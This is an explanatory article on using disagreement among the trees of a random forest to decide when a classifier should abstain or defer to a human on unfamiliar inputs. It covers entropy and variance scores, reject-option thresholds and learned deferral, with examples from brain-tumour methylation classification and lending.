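# Tree disagreement in random forests as a signal for abstaining or deferring on out-of-distribution inputs

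## Random forests, unfamiliar inputs and the choice not to answer

A random forest is a prediction model that combines many decision trees, each built from a slightly different version of the same data. The forest averages the trees' predictions when the outcome is a number. When the outcome is a class, it takes a majority vote or averages the trees' class probabilities. Forests suit data in tables, such as laboratory measurements or loan applications, and some are used where a wrong answer does real harm.

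The Heidelberg classifier, which pathologists use to help diagnose brain tumours, is one of these. It takes a profile of DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical marks on the DNA in a tissue sample, and returns a list of tissue classes with a score for each. Version 12.5, which *Gliomatosis cerebri in children* describes as a random forest, covers 184 tumour types. A top score above 0.9 counts as a match and one below 0.3 as "no match".

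In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of the Heidelberg classifier on samples from 96 children at a hospital in Qatar. Ten of the samples contained no tumour; most of these came from malformed blood vessels or from tissue linked to epilepsy. The classifier gave only two of the ten a score above 0.9, and whenever its score was above 0.3, it correctly labelled the sample as normal tissue. A separate classifier from the US National Institutes of Health did worse, labelling three of the ten as low-grade glioma, a brain tumour, with scores above 0.9. Relying on those labels alone could have led to needless cancer treatment.

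The Heidelberg classifier had classes for such samples, and even an earlier version included nine non-tumour classes alongside its 82 tumour classes, according to *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*. A sample of a kind missing from the reference data has no matching class, but the classifier still returns scores that add up to one. Its users would like a warning when this happens, and a forest seems to supply one with no extra work, because it contains hundreds of trees whose predictions for the sample can be compared. Can disagreement among the trees, or spread, show that the model should not answer?

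### How a forest makes a prediction

Suppose a lender has a table of past applicants with their income, existing debt and whether they repaid. To build a decision tree, an algorithm searches the whole table for the single split that best separates those who repaid from those who did not, such as "income above 30,000". It then splits each resulting group in the same way until the groups are small or uniform. Each split uses one feature (a column of the table) and one threshold, so the final groups, called leaves, are rectangular boxes in the space of possible applicants. A new applicant follows the splits to one leaf, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases there, or the share of each class.

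Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2016) point out in *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* that the boxes of an ordinary tree cover the whole space. This includes regions with no training cases, so the tree gives an answer for any input, however unusual.

Single trees are also unstable. Changing a few training records may change the first split, and then everything below it changes too. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, which makes use of this instability by training each tree on its own random sample of the training data. Each sample is as large as the original dataset but drawn with replacement, so some records appear several times and about a third do not appear at all.

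Each training case is left out of roughly a third of the trees in a random forest, and the combined prediction of those trees is the case's out-of-bag prediction. It behaves much like a prediction for a new case, which let Breiman estimate a forest's error without setting aside a test set. The estimate applies only to new cases from the same source as the training data, because the left-out cases came from that source too.

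Averaging helps because part of each tree's error comes from the particular sample it was trained on. One tree puts the income threshold a little too high, another a little too low, and the average is closer to the truth. Breiman's 1996 argument shows that, for numerical predictions, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the separate predictions, and the gap grows with how much those predictions vary. The variation that averaging removes from the forest's error is therefore the same variation one might read as a warning. Voting on classes has no such guarantee. Where most trees favour the wrong class, voting makes the forest choose it more consistently than a single tree would.

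Errors that all the trees share do not cancel, and bagged trees can share many of them. If income is by far the best predictor, nearly every tree will split on income first, whatever its sample. Feature subsampling makes the trees differ more by letting each split choose only from a random subset of the features, so some trees have to start with debt. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) combined feature subsampling with bagging to lower the correlation between trees without losing much accuracy. In the most extreme setting, each split could use only one randomly drawn feature. Breiman's theoretical bound on a forest's error depends on the accuracy of the individual trees and the correlation between them.

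Breiman designed the randomness in a forest to make the trees' average prediction more accurate, not to expose gaps in the training data. It may also expose them, but that needs a separate argument.

### Uncertainty, abstaining and deferring

A loan prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The lender may have records of hundreds of applicants like the new one, of whom about half repaid. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from noise or overlap in the data, and more records of the same kind would not remove it. Alternatively, the lender may have records of almost nobody like the new applicant. This uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, give the coin flip as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, because a person can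 know everything about the coin and still not know how it will land.

Epistemic uncertainty has two sources. There may be too little data to identify the best model of the chosen type, and even the best possible model of that type may fit the problem badly. This distinction matters for random forests because every model in the ensemble is a tree. Disagreement between trees can reflect a shortage of data, but it is a poor guide to a fault that all the trees share.

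For the hundreds of similar applicants, every tree can return a repayment chance close to one half, so the trees agree even though the outcome is uncertain. A low top score and a wide spread among the trees are separate warnings, and a system that uses only one will miss cases the other would catch. The Heidelberg threshold applies to the score, so it can hold back a sample either because its class is ambiguous or because it resembles nothing in the reference data, but it doesn't show which. Formulas based on entropy or variance quantify these two sources of uncertainty.

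How to respond to a warning is a separate choice. The system can abstain, which means giving no answer, or defer, which means passing the case to a person or another system. Heidelberg practice includes both. A "no match" result is an abstention, because the classifier offers no diagnosis. Scores between 0.3 and 0.9 are indeterminate, and *DNA methylation as a diagnostic tool* describes how neuropathologists and molecular pathologists work on such cases together, sometimes with further laboratory tests. A low score in these cases can have an ordinary cause, such as a sample with few tumour cells, and the remaining information may still help the people who take over.

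Abstaining leaves somebody without an answer, while deferring takes the time of whoever receives the case and helps only if that person or system does better than the forest on the deferred cases. A pathologist with a microscope usually has information that the methylation profile lacks, but a loan officer who sees the same two columns the forest uses may have no extra information.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

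An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a source or region that the training data do not represent. The term covers several situations, and a warning signal that works in one can fail in another.

Some inputs have values outside the training range, such as an applicant who earns ten times as much as anyone in the lender's table. Each tree sends this applicant to one of its existing boxes and returns the outcome of the people in it. A tree that predicts numbers can only return averages of outcomes in its training data. *Using random forests to model 90-day hometime in people with stroke* describes this as an advantage, since a forest trained on a quantity that runs from 0 to 90 days can never predict 95. But it also means that a prediction can look ordinary even when the input is extreme.

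Other inputs are new combinations of familiar values. High incomes and heavy debts are each common in the table, but no past applicant had both. A new applicant with both would pass a check of each column separately. In *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, Lu and Ishwaran (2026) list unusual combinations, along with changes in how the features depend on one another, among the ways inputs can depart from the training data while the model's prediction still looks routine. They also distinguish inputs that are unusual only in features with no bearing on the outcome, for which there may be little reason to withhold the prediction.

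A case belongs to a new class when its correct label is not among those the model can predict. For the lender, this could be an application under a stolen identity, when the forest can predict only "repaid" or "defaulted". The problem is ongoing for brain tumours. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* notes that some tumour types remain poorly characterised, so a reference set cannot be complete. The forest's vote still selects one of the listed classes, which is always wrong for a case from a new class.

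The last kind is a change in the relation between features and outcome. In a recession, for example, applicants with the same incomes and debts as before might default more often. If nothing else has changed, the inputs look exactly as they did in training. Lu and Ishwaran state that their own detector, and others that work from the inputs, cannot detect a pure change of this kind. Tree disagreement can't detect it either, because a trained forest is fixed. Each tree makes the same prediction for an applicant with a given record before and after the recession, so the spread of predictions stays the same. Detecting the change requires new outcomes or extra assumptions about how the world has changed.

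Real cases often mix these. *A multimodal dataset for precision oncology in head and neck cancer* describes a forest that predicts recurrence and survival and was tested on patients whose cancer began in the oropharynx, a site absent from the training data. The predictions were poorest for that group. These patients may have unusual measurements or unusual combinations of familiar ones, and the same measurements may also relate differently to survival. Only some of these differences could make the trees disagree.

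### Why disagreement might be a signal

When the training data clearly support one answer, trees built from different samples and features should still reach it. For example, if a lender has data on thousands of low-debt applicants who nearly all repaid, every tree will give much the same prediction for the next one. Otherwise, the prediction depends on the random details of each tree's construction, so the trees should disagree. Similarly, Shaker and Hüllermeier take it as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty when several hypotheses are plausible given the data but lead to quite different predictions.

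Using tree disagreement to decide when to abstain assumes that trees guess differently where they lack training data. If that assumption fails, wide disagreement may still be a reason for caution, but agreement is no longer a reason for confidence. Trees can agree because the data support one answer or because they all extrapolate in the same way where data are missing, and their agreement alone doesn't show which is the case.

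The second possibility is more dangerous in a deployed system, because a false alarm takes up some of a pathologist's time, while a missed alarm lets through an answer that appears well supported.

### Where the idea came from

Disagreement among models was used as a signal before random forests existed. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed it in *Query by Committee* (1992) as a way to choose which example to label next. They trained a committee of models on the same labelled examples and looked for an input that half of the committee classified as positive and half as negative. A "teacher" then provided the true label for that input. They called this selection rule the "principle of maximal disagreement".

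In their simplest illustration, the committee guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1. Each labelled example shows whether some point lies above or below that number. After a few examples, the number must lie in the gap between the highest point known to be below it and the lowest point known to be above it. Each committee member picks a number at random from that gap, so the members agree about every point outside it, where the examples already determine the answer, and can disagree only about points inside it. A query that splits the committee evenly cuts the remaining possibilities roughly in half.

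Here the assumption about different guesses holds by construction, because the members are random draws from all the rules that fit the data. A random forest instead grows each tree by taking the best available split at every step on a resampled copy of the same table, which doesn't ensure that the trees cover the full range of rules the data allow.

LIMSWiki's encyclopedia article *Random forest* credits Tin Kam Ho with the first algorithm for random decision forests, in 1995. Bagging followed in 1996. Breiman's 2001 paper combined bagging with random feature choice. He traced the start of his ideas to work by Yali Amit and Donald Geman on recognising handwritten characters. The paper already treats the trees' vote as a measure of confidence, which rises with the correct class's lead over the others. Breiman called this lead the margin. It can be computed only when the correct class is known,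 so it helps in studying a forest but cannot serve as a warning on a new input.

In 2009, Frank Hutter used the variance between the trees' predictions for a new input as a measure of uncertainty. He was working on Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses a model's predictions and their uncertainty to decide which option to try next. In that setting, high variance marks an option worth trying, much as in query by committee, and a misleading value wastes one trial. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who credit Hutter with the measure, already doubted it in 2016. They cite an experiment in which the uncertainty of decision forests failed to rise smoothly as inputs moved away from the training data.

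A score used to decide when to abstain must be more reliable, since nobody checks the cases it lets through. Shaker and Hüllermeier studied this use in 2020 with forests of 50 trees that could abstain on the inputs where their uncertainty was highest. The test cases were a random 30% of the data sets that also supplied the training cases, so they included difficult inputs but no OOD ones.

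## Computing a disagreement score from the trees

Computing a disagreement score requires each tree's prediction, not just the forest's average. In classification, each tree's prediction comes from the class shares in the leaf that the new input reaches. If a loan applicant lands in a leaf with three past applicants who all repaid, the raw share of repayers is 100%, but three people are weak evidence for such a high estimate.

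Shaker and Hüllermeier therefore apply the Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf:

probability of a class = (cases of that class in the leaf + 1) / (all cases in the leaf + number of classes)

With two classes, a leaf with three repayers out of three gets a corrected estimate of 4/5, or 0.8, and a leaf with thirty out of thirty gets 31/32, or about 0.97. The correction moves the estimates of small leaves strongly towards an even split and barely changes those of large ones.

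### Entropy scores for classes

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the classes. With two classes it is 0 when one of them has probability 1, and 1 when both have probability 0.5. The standard scores apply it at two different points:

- Total uncertainty: average the trees' probabilities, then take the entropy of that average.
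- Aleatoric uncertainty: take the entropy of each tree's probabilities, then average the results.
- Epistemic uncertainty: subtract the aleatoric part from the total. This difference is the mutual information.

If we learned which tree to trust, only that tree's entropy would remain, so the average of the trees' entropies is the uncertainty we would expect to remain. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which tree to trust. This difference is never negative, and it is zero only when all the trees return the same probabilities.

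Here are the scores, in bits, for five patterns of predictions about one applicant:

| Trees' probabilities of repayment | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 0.8, half 0.2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| All 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first three patterns have the same average, 0.5, and so the same total. A system that uses only the forest's averaged probability can't distinguish them. In the last pattern both scores are low, and they would be just as low if the applicant defaulted, because the formulas use only the trees' predictions.

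Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. It is highest, at 1 bit, when half the trees predict 0 and half predict 1. Predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance, score only 0.28 bits. The score also depends on where the predictions lie. Predictions spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 score 0.04, while a spread of the same width between 0.45 and 0.85 scores 0.08. A deployed system can therefore have a modest score despite a serious lack of data.

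The aleatoric part can also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, because it describes the mix of outcomes among the training cases in the leaf, and an unusual applicant may have little in common with them.

### Variance scores for numbers

When the outcome is a number, each tree predicts the mean outcome in its leaf, and the usual disagreement score is the variance of these means. Suppose four trees predict that the lender will recover 10, 12, 14 and 16 thousand dollars from a defaulted loan. Their average is 13, the squared differences from that average are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. Some software divides the sum of the squared differences by the number of trees minus one, which gives 6.7 here but makes almost no difference with 500 trees.

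This variance leaves out the differences between past loans in the same leaf. The law of total variance adds them:

total variance = average variance within the leaves + variance of the trees' means

If the recovered amounts within each leaf have a variance of 9, the total variance is 9 + 5 = 14, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 thousand dollars. As with entropy, the first term represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic. The sum is useful for judging how far off the prediction could be, but only the second term measures disagreement between the trees.

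Mutual information discounts disagreement that is small compared with the noise, while the variance of the means counts it in full. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, relates the two measures when every member predicts a normal distribution with the same variance. Mutual information is then at most ½ log₂(1 + variance of the means / variance within members). For the defaulted loan, this bound is 0.32 bits. If the variance within leaves were 90 instead of 9, the bound would drop to 0.04 bits, although the four trees would still predict 10, 12, 14 and 16.

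### Settings that change the score

Two forests with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different disagreement scores, often because their leaves differ in size. According to *Random Forests for Big Data* (2015), trees in a forest typically keep splitting until every leaf is pure, meaning it contains only one class. Without the Laplace correction, a pure leaf gives a probability of 0 or 1. Each tree's entropy is then zero, so the aleatoric part is also zero and all uncertainty counts as epistemic.

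The lender has hundreds of similar past applicants, about half of whom repaid. Fully grown trees divide this region into tiny boxes, each containing one or a few of those applicants. A new applicant falls into a repayer's box in roughly half of the trees and a defaulter's box in the rest. The mutual information is therefore close to its maximum of 1 bit, even though the lender has plenty of data. A system that treats this score as a sign that an applicant is unfamiliar will defer familiar applicants whose outcomes are simply hard to predict.

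The Laplace correction doesn't solve the problem. It makes a leaf with a single case give a probability of 2/3 or 1/3, either of which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. An even split among the trees then scores 0.92 aleatoric and only 0.08 epistemic, down from the maximum epistemic score of 1 without the correction. Trees that disagree because data are scarce get the same low score, so the correction can hide a real warning as well as a false one. Larger leaves work better, since a leaf with dozens of applicants can itself show that half of them repaid.

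The Python library scikit-learn, which Shaker and Hüllermeier used for their forests, grows full trees and returns raw class shares by default, so anyone who wants different behavior has to set it deliberately. Shaker and Hüllermeier limited their trees to a depth of 10, meaning at most ten splits from the top of the tree to a leaf. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) follows their method with 100 trees of depth 4 on a wine dataset. Scores from such different forests are not comparable, even when the formula is the same.

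Wimmer and colleagues tested the effect of class overlap on simulated data with two features and four classes. As they moved the classes closer together, both the aleatoric and the epistemic scores of a random forest rose. The epistemic score of an ensemble of small neural networks, trained on resampled data in the same way, stayed low and almost constant. When they let the trees grow deeper in a separate test, the aleatoric score fell sharply, but the epistemic score barely changed, although they had expected it to rise. Depth alone therefore doesn't inflate the epistemic score, and the argument about pure leaves also requires classes that overlap.

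Accuracy is a poor guide to the right leaf size. It stayed fairly stable in the depth test, and *Random Forests for Big Data* reports only slightly fewer errors with full trees than with trees limited to 500 leaves. The forest's predicted probabilities are more sensitive. In simulations with forests of 250 trees, *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) found that more leaves consistently worsened one measure of calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. This also affects total uncertainty, which depends on the forest's averaged probabilities.

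The number of trees matters less. Adding trees makes the score steadier but doesn't drive it to zero, because the spread between single trees settles at a fixed value. Wimmer and colleagues found fairly stable scores for ensembles of 2 to 50 members. Very small ensembles tend to score low, though, because the formula compares each member with an average in which that member has a large share. In one of their image tests, which used neural networks, going from ten members to five lowered the average epistemic score from 0.071 to 0.059 and left the aleatoric score at 0.048. A threshold chosen for one forest should therefore not be reused for a much smaller one.

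The trees' agreement can be misleading when each split can choose among many features, because similar trees can agree closely on an answer that a new training set would change. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) explains that having more features to choose from makes the trees more alike and moves the forest's predictions closer to 0 or 1. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (2013) used a method called the infinitesimal jackknife to estimate how much a spam filter's averaged prediction would vary with new training data. Many predictions had large standard errors when each split could choose among all 57 features, but almost all the standard errors were below 0.1 with only five features per split.

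Finally, one can compare blocks of trees instead of single trees. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) trains 200 forests of 100 trees each and interprets the spread across the forests as epistemic uncertainty. Averaging within each forest removes much of the disagreement among its trees. If single trees vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, averages of 100 trees have a standard deviation of only 0.2. The disagreement among all the trees equals the disagreement between blocks plus the disagreement within them. Comparing blocks measures only the disagreement between them, which shrinks as the blocks grow, as Kirsch confirmed with forests of 1 to 64 trees.

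Bagging whole forests slows this loss. When each forest gets its own resample of the data, its trees share that resample's peculiarities, which averaging within the forest doesn't remove. The spread between such forests reflects how much the final answer depends on the training data more than how much individual trees differ. It can be a useful score, but it needs its own threshold.

### Scores from inside the leaf

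Shaker and Hüllermeier also propose a score that works with a single tree, based on relative likelihood. It measures how much the cases in a leaf tell us about the true share of repayers. We first compute a plausibility for every possible share θ. This is the probability of the leaf's outcomes if θ were correct, divided by their probability under the best-fitting share, so the best-fitting share has plausibility 1.

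The support for "repaid" comes from taking, for each θ, the smaller of its plausibility and 2θ − 1, which is the margin by which θ favours repayment. The highest value over all θ is the support. The support for "defaulted" uses 1 − 2θ in the same way. Then:

- Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the two supports.

High epistemic uncertainty thus means that the data in the leaf are compatible with a strong preference for either class. A leaf with one repayer and one defaulter scores 0.62 epistemic and 0.38 aleatoric. With ten of each, the epistemic score falls to 0.33. With a hundred of each, it falls to 0.14 and the aleatoric score rises to 0.86. If every tree returned 0.5, mutual information would be zero in all three cases, whereas the relative-likelihood score depends on how much data supports that 0.5.

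For a forest, Shaker and Hüllermeier average the relative-likelihood scores over the trees, so a system that relied on these scores alone could miss a complete split in the forest. Suppose half the trees send an applicant to leaves with thirty repayers and no defaulters, and the other half to leaves with thirty defaulters and no repayers. Each leaf looks conclusive by itself, so the averaged epistemic score is almost zero, but the mutual information, with the Laplace correction, is 0.80 bits. In their abstention tests, which had no OOD inputs, Shaker and Hüllermeier saw no systematic difference in performance between the two approaches.

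Neither method checks how close the cases in a leaf are to the new input, so an applicant with an extreme income can still get a low score from both.

For numerical predictions, the score can be based on the variance within leaves. In *Evaluating High-Variance Leaves as Uncertainty Measure for Random Forest Regression*, Dutschmann and Baumann (2021) tested this idea in drug design, where forests predict properties of molecules. They called a leaf "high-variance" if the standard deviation of its outcomes was more than half that of the whole dataset. Their score was the share of trees whose prediction came from such a leaf, and they compared it with the standard deviation of the predictions across trees.

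The comparison covered 32 datasets with two ways of describing the molecules, 64 cases in all, and used forests of 500 trees. Each score was judged by removing up to half of the predictions, starting with the most uncertain, and tracking the error of those that remained. The measure was the area between this error curve and the curve of an ideal score that always removed the largest errors first, so a smaller area is better. The area for high-variance leaves averaged 114.9% of the area for the standard deviation across trees with one description of the molecules, and 108.7% with the other.

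Results on individual datasets ranged from 80.1% to 136.9%, so a small study could easily have found the other score better. Dutschmann and Baumann suggest that the standard deviation did better because trees can disagree even when each of their leaves is uniform, which within-leaf variance can't detect. Correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.86, so a combination might do better than either, though they did not try one. The test molecules came from the same datasets as the training molecules, so the result is about detecting errors on familiar kinds of input.

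Quantile regression forests keep all the outcomes in each leaf, not just their mean. The forest can then estimate a whole distribution of outcomes and give a range for the prediction (*Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, 2025). Like the total variance, this range reflects both noise in the outcomes and disagreement among the trees.

### What current software offers

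Most forest libraries were built to return an average, so users often have to choose the score themselves. For classification, scikit-learn gives access to every fitted tree, and the entropy scores take only a few lines of code. For regression, *mlr3mbo* (Becker, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), an R toolbox for Bayesian optimization, offers ready-made estimates, including the variance of the trees' means, one based on the law of total variance, and the jackknife-after-bootstrap.

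The jackknife estimates how much the forest's average depends on individual training cases. For each case, it averages only the trees trained without that case and compares the result with the whole forest's average. It adds up the squared differences and subtracts a correction for the noise from using a limited number of trees. If the result is negative, the toolbox returns zero.

That correction is about 1.7 times the variance among the trees, multiplied by the number of training cases and divided by the number of trees, so with 1,000 cases and 500 trees it is 3.4 times that variance. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the forest has too few trees to measure the effect, and a system that treats zero as certainty would answer when it should not. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* also argues that jackknife estimates need too many resamples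 to be practical.

A small leaf with a few identical outcomes has a variance of zero, so a score computed with the law of total variance can underestimate the uncertainty. Becker and colleagues mention setting a minimum leaf variance, for example 0.01, to prevent this. The right minimum depends on the units of the outcome, since 0.01 is negligible for loans in dollars but far too large for a quantity that varies by a few thousandths.

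In their benchmark on search problems that mix numbers and categories, the best configuration used the law of total variance. Switching to the variance of the means lowered its score by 0.05, switching to the jackknife lowered it by 0.08, and cutting the forest from 500 trees to 10 lowered it by 0.15. Starting from the initial configuration, however, changing the estimator changed the score by only 0.01. The benchmark rewards finding good options quickly, so it offers little guidance on which estimator to use for deciding when to abstain.

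### Catching errors and catching unfamiliar inputs

The best score for catching likely errors may differ from the best score for catching OOD inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, tested the two tasks separately. To test error detection, they trained a forest of 20 trees to predict the type of tree cover on a piece of land. They removed test cases in order of uncertainty and averaged the error rate on the remaining cases across every possible fraction removed.

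The two measures of total uncertainty gave lower average error than mutual information. Ranking cases by one minus the forest's highest averaged probability gave an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.234 for the entropy of the averaged probabilities and 0.276 for mutual information. On a second dataset, of poker hands, the figures were 0.156, 0.171 and 0.224.

The lender's example shows why. When every tree returns 0.5, the forest will be wrong about half the time, yet mutual information is zero, so ranking by it puts the case among the safest. An error does the same harm whether it comes from noise or from missing knowledge, so a score for catching errors should include both. Hofman and colleagues prove that the best order ranks cases by their expected loss, which total uncertainty estimates if it is computed with the same loss. They add that this works only to the extent that the model's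 uncertainty reflects its real chance of error. On an OOD input, it may not reflect that chance well.

For OOD detection, they found that mutual information did best, but the evidence is narrower and comes from neural networks rather than forests. In one test, they gave pictures of house numbers to an ensemble of five networks trained to classify small photographs. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.872, meaning that a random house number scored higher than a random familiar photograph 87.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A score based on squared differences between the networks reached 0.868, and one that counts only disagreement about the top class reached 0.776.

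All three are epistemic scores, so this test doesn't show that mutual information beats total uncertainty. Kirsch compared those two on networks trained on handwritten digits and then given images of clothing. Total uncertainty (entropy) did slightly better at every network size, with an AUROC of 0.833 against 0.824 for the smallest networks and 0.851 against 0.848 for the largest. Mutual information has the clearer rationale for OOD detection because it excludes the noise that familiar inputs also have, but its advantage varies with the model and the kind of unfamiliar input.

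A system that has to catch errors and OOD inputs can compute total uncertainty and mutual information for every case and give each score its own threshold, since both come from the same tree probabilities.

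## Setting the threshold for deferral

To act on an uncertainty score, a system needs a threshold above which it abstains or defers. Four kinds of rule for setting this threshold are common, and each requires different information.

| Rule | Decline a case when | What the designer must have |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | its expected error cost exceeds the cost of declining | both costs in the same unit, and accurate class probabilities |
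| Target error rate | its score is above the highest threshold that keeps errors among answered cases below a target | labelled cases that played no part in training |
| Fixed budget | its score is in the top few percent | the reviewers' capacity and a sample of scores, without labels |
| Learned deferral | the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model | the reviewer's past decisions, with the true labels |

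### Chow's cost rule

C. K. Chow derived the cost rule in 1957 and analysed how it trades errors against refusals in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose every error costs 1 and every refusal costs c. If the model's top class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is above 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the system answers when the top probability is above 0.8. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so declining never helps if a refusal costs 0.5 or more.

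Different errors often have different costs. Suppose a lender loses 10,000 dollars on a default and 1,000 dollars by refusing someone who would have repaid, while a manual review costs 200 dollars. For an applicant whose chance of default is q, the expected cost is 10,000q dollars for approval and 1,000(1 − q) dollars for refusal. The lender should approve when q is below 2%, refuse when it is above 80%, and send everyone in between to a reviewer. An applicant with a 10% chance of default goes to review even though the forest predicts a 90% chance of repayment. The 200 dollars should include the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes.

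Chow's rule uses the probability of an error, which the forest's averaged probabilities estimate directly. Mutual information can't replace them in the rule because a score of 0.3 bits doesn't correspond to any particular chance of error. To use mutual information this way, the designer must first measure on labelled cases how often the forest is wrong at each level of the score.

The estimated probabilities must also be accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. These errors can be large on unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which declines cases where classes overlap, from novelty rejection,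 which declines cases unlike the training data. According to *Towards Knowledge Uncertainty Estimation for Open Set Recognition* (Pires, Barandas and colleagues, 2020), Chow's rule was designed for ambiguity rejection. Most classifiers become more confident further from the boundary between the known classes, so a case from a new class can get a high top probability and be accepted.

### Error targets and review budgets

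Errors and refusals are hard to weigh against each other when they have different units, such as missed tumours and pathologists' hours. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) analyse two ways to avoid this comparison in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The designer can set a target error rate and let the system answer as many cases as possible within it, or set the coverage and minimise the errors among the answered cases. They prove that both lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule, which is to answer cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, decline those above it, and, if necessary, decide at random which of the cases exactly at the threshold to answer.

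The random choice matters for forests because many cases can have the same score. If 50 trees each return a repayment chance of 0 or 1, the mutual information has only 26 possible values. One threshold might defer 4% of cases and the next 9%, so a system with a 5% deferral budget has to choose at random which of the tied cases to defer.

The three rules are equivalent only if the score ranks cases by expected loss. Mutual information often does not, so using a review budget on the cases with the highest mutual information may leave more errors among the answered cases than using it on those with the highest total uncertainty.

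*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) points out that a fixed deferral budget suits a system limited by how fast people can process deferred cases. The designer can set a threshold once, so that about 5% of familiar cases exceed it, or defer the 5% of each day's cases with the most tree disagreement. If many unusual cases arrive at once, the queue grows under a fixed threshold, while under a daily quota it stays the same length and the system answers the overflow itself. The fixed threshold is safer if cases can wait for review.

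### Learning when a reviewer would do better

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same cost, but a reviewer may be excellent on some cases and poor on others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) lets the cost of deferring depend on the reviewer's answer. If all errors cost the same and the reviewer's time costs nothing, the best rule is to defer when the reviewer's chance of being right on the input is at least as high as the model's top class probability. A forest that is 90% sure should then defer if the reviewer would be right 95% of the time, while one that is only 70% sure should keep the case if the reviewer would be right 60% of the time.

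This rule avoids reviews that cannot help. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that deferring whenever confidence is low can fail when labels are very noisy, because whoever takes over may do no better. The same is true of the loan officer who sees only the forest's two columns.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, with a loss function that suits neural networks. A simpler method, which a forest can also use, trains one model for the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compares their probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag show that this simpler method can fail when the models are too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, so the classifier should concentrate on the smaller one. A classifier trained without regard to the expert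 fits neither group because it tries to fit both.

Either way, the designer needs a record of the reviewer's decisions on cases with known outcomes, and that record can go out of date within hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' method adjusts deferral to the reviewer's recent right and wrong answers. Once deployed, the system can observe these answers only for the cases it defers, so it has little data on the reviewer if it rarely defers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead uses the number of cases the reviewer has handled, and trains the deferral rule to keep the deferral rate within set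 limits.

When a team reviews the deferred cases, the assignment must also respect each reviewer's capacity, since the best reviewer can't take every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) assigns suspected fraud cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

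A learned deferral rule is itself a model fitted to familiar cases, so it can fail on OOD inputs. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this with models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They compared two learned rules with five uncertainty scores on ordinary test images and on copies with added blur or noise. On noisy images, one learned rule consistently deferred images the model would have classified correctly and kept the ones it got wrong.

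The uncertainty scores generally did better, but only two of the five still worked as expected on noisy images, and the variance across ten separately trained networks was not one of the two. A small change in the threshold also sometimes made a system defer every image. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried photographs from a different camera, all the models classified them too poorly for a test of deferral to be meaningful.

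*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) puts a separate OOD check before the learned rule. Inputs that the check flags go straight to a person, so the learned rule handles only inputs that resemble its training data.

### Choosing the threshold from data

Each training case is used to train about 63% of the trees in a forest, and those trees tend to agree on its outcome. Disagreement scores computed from all the trees are therefore too low for training cases, and a threshold based on them would defer too many new cases.

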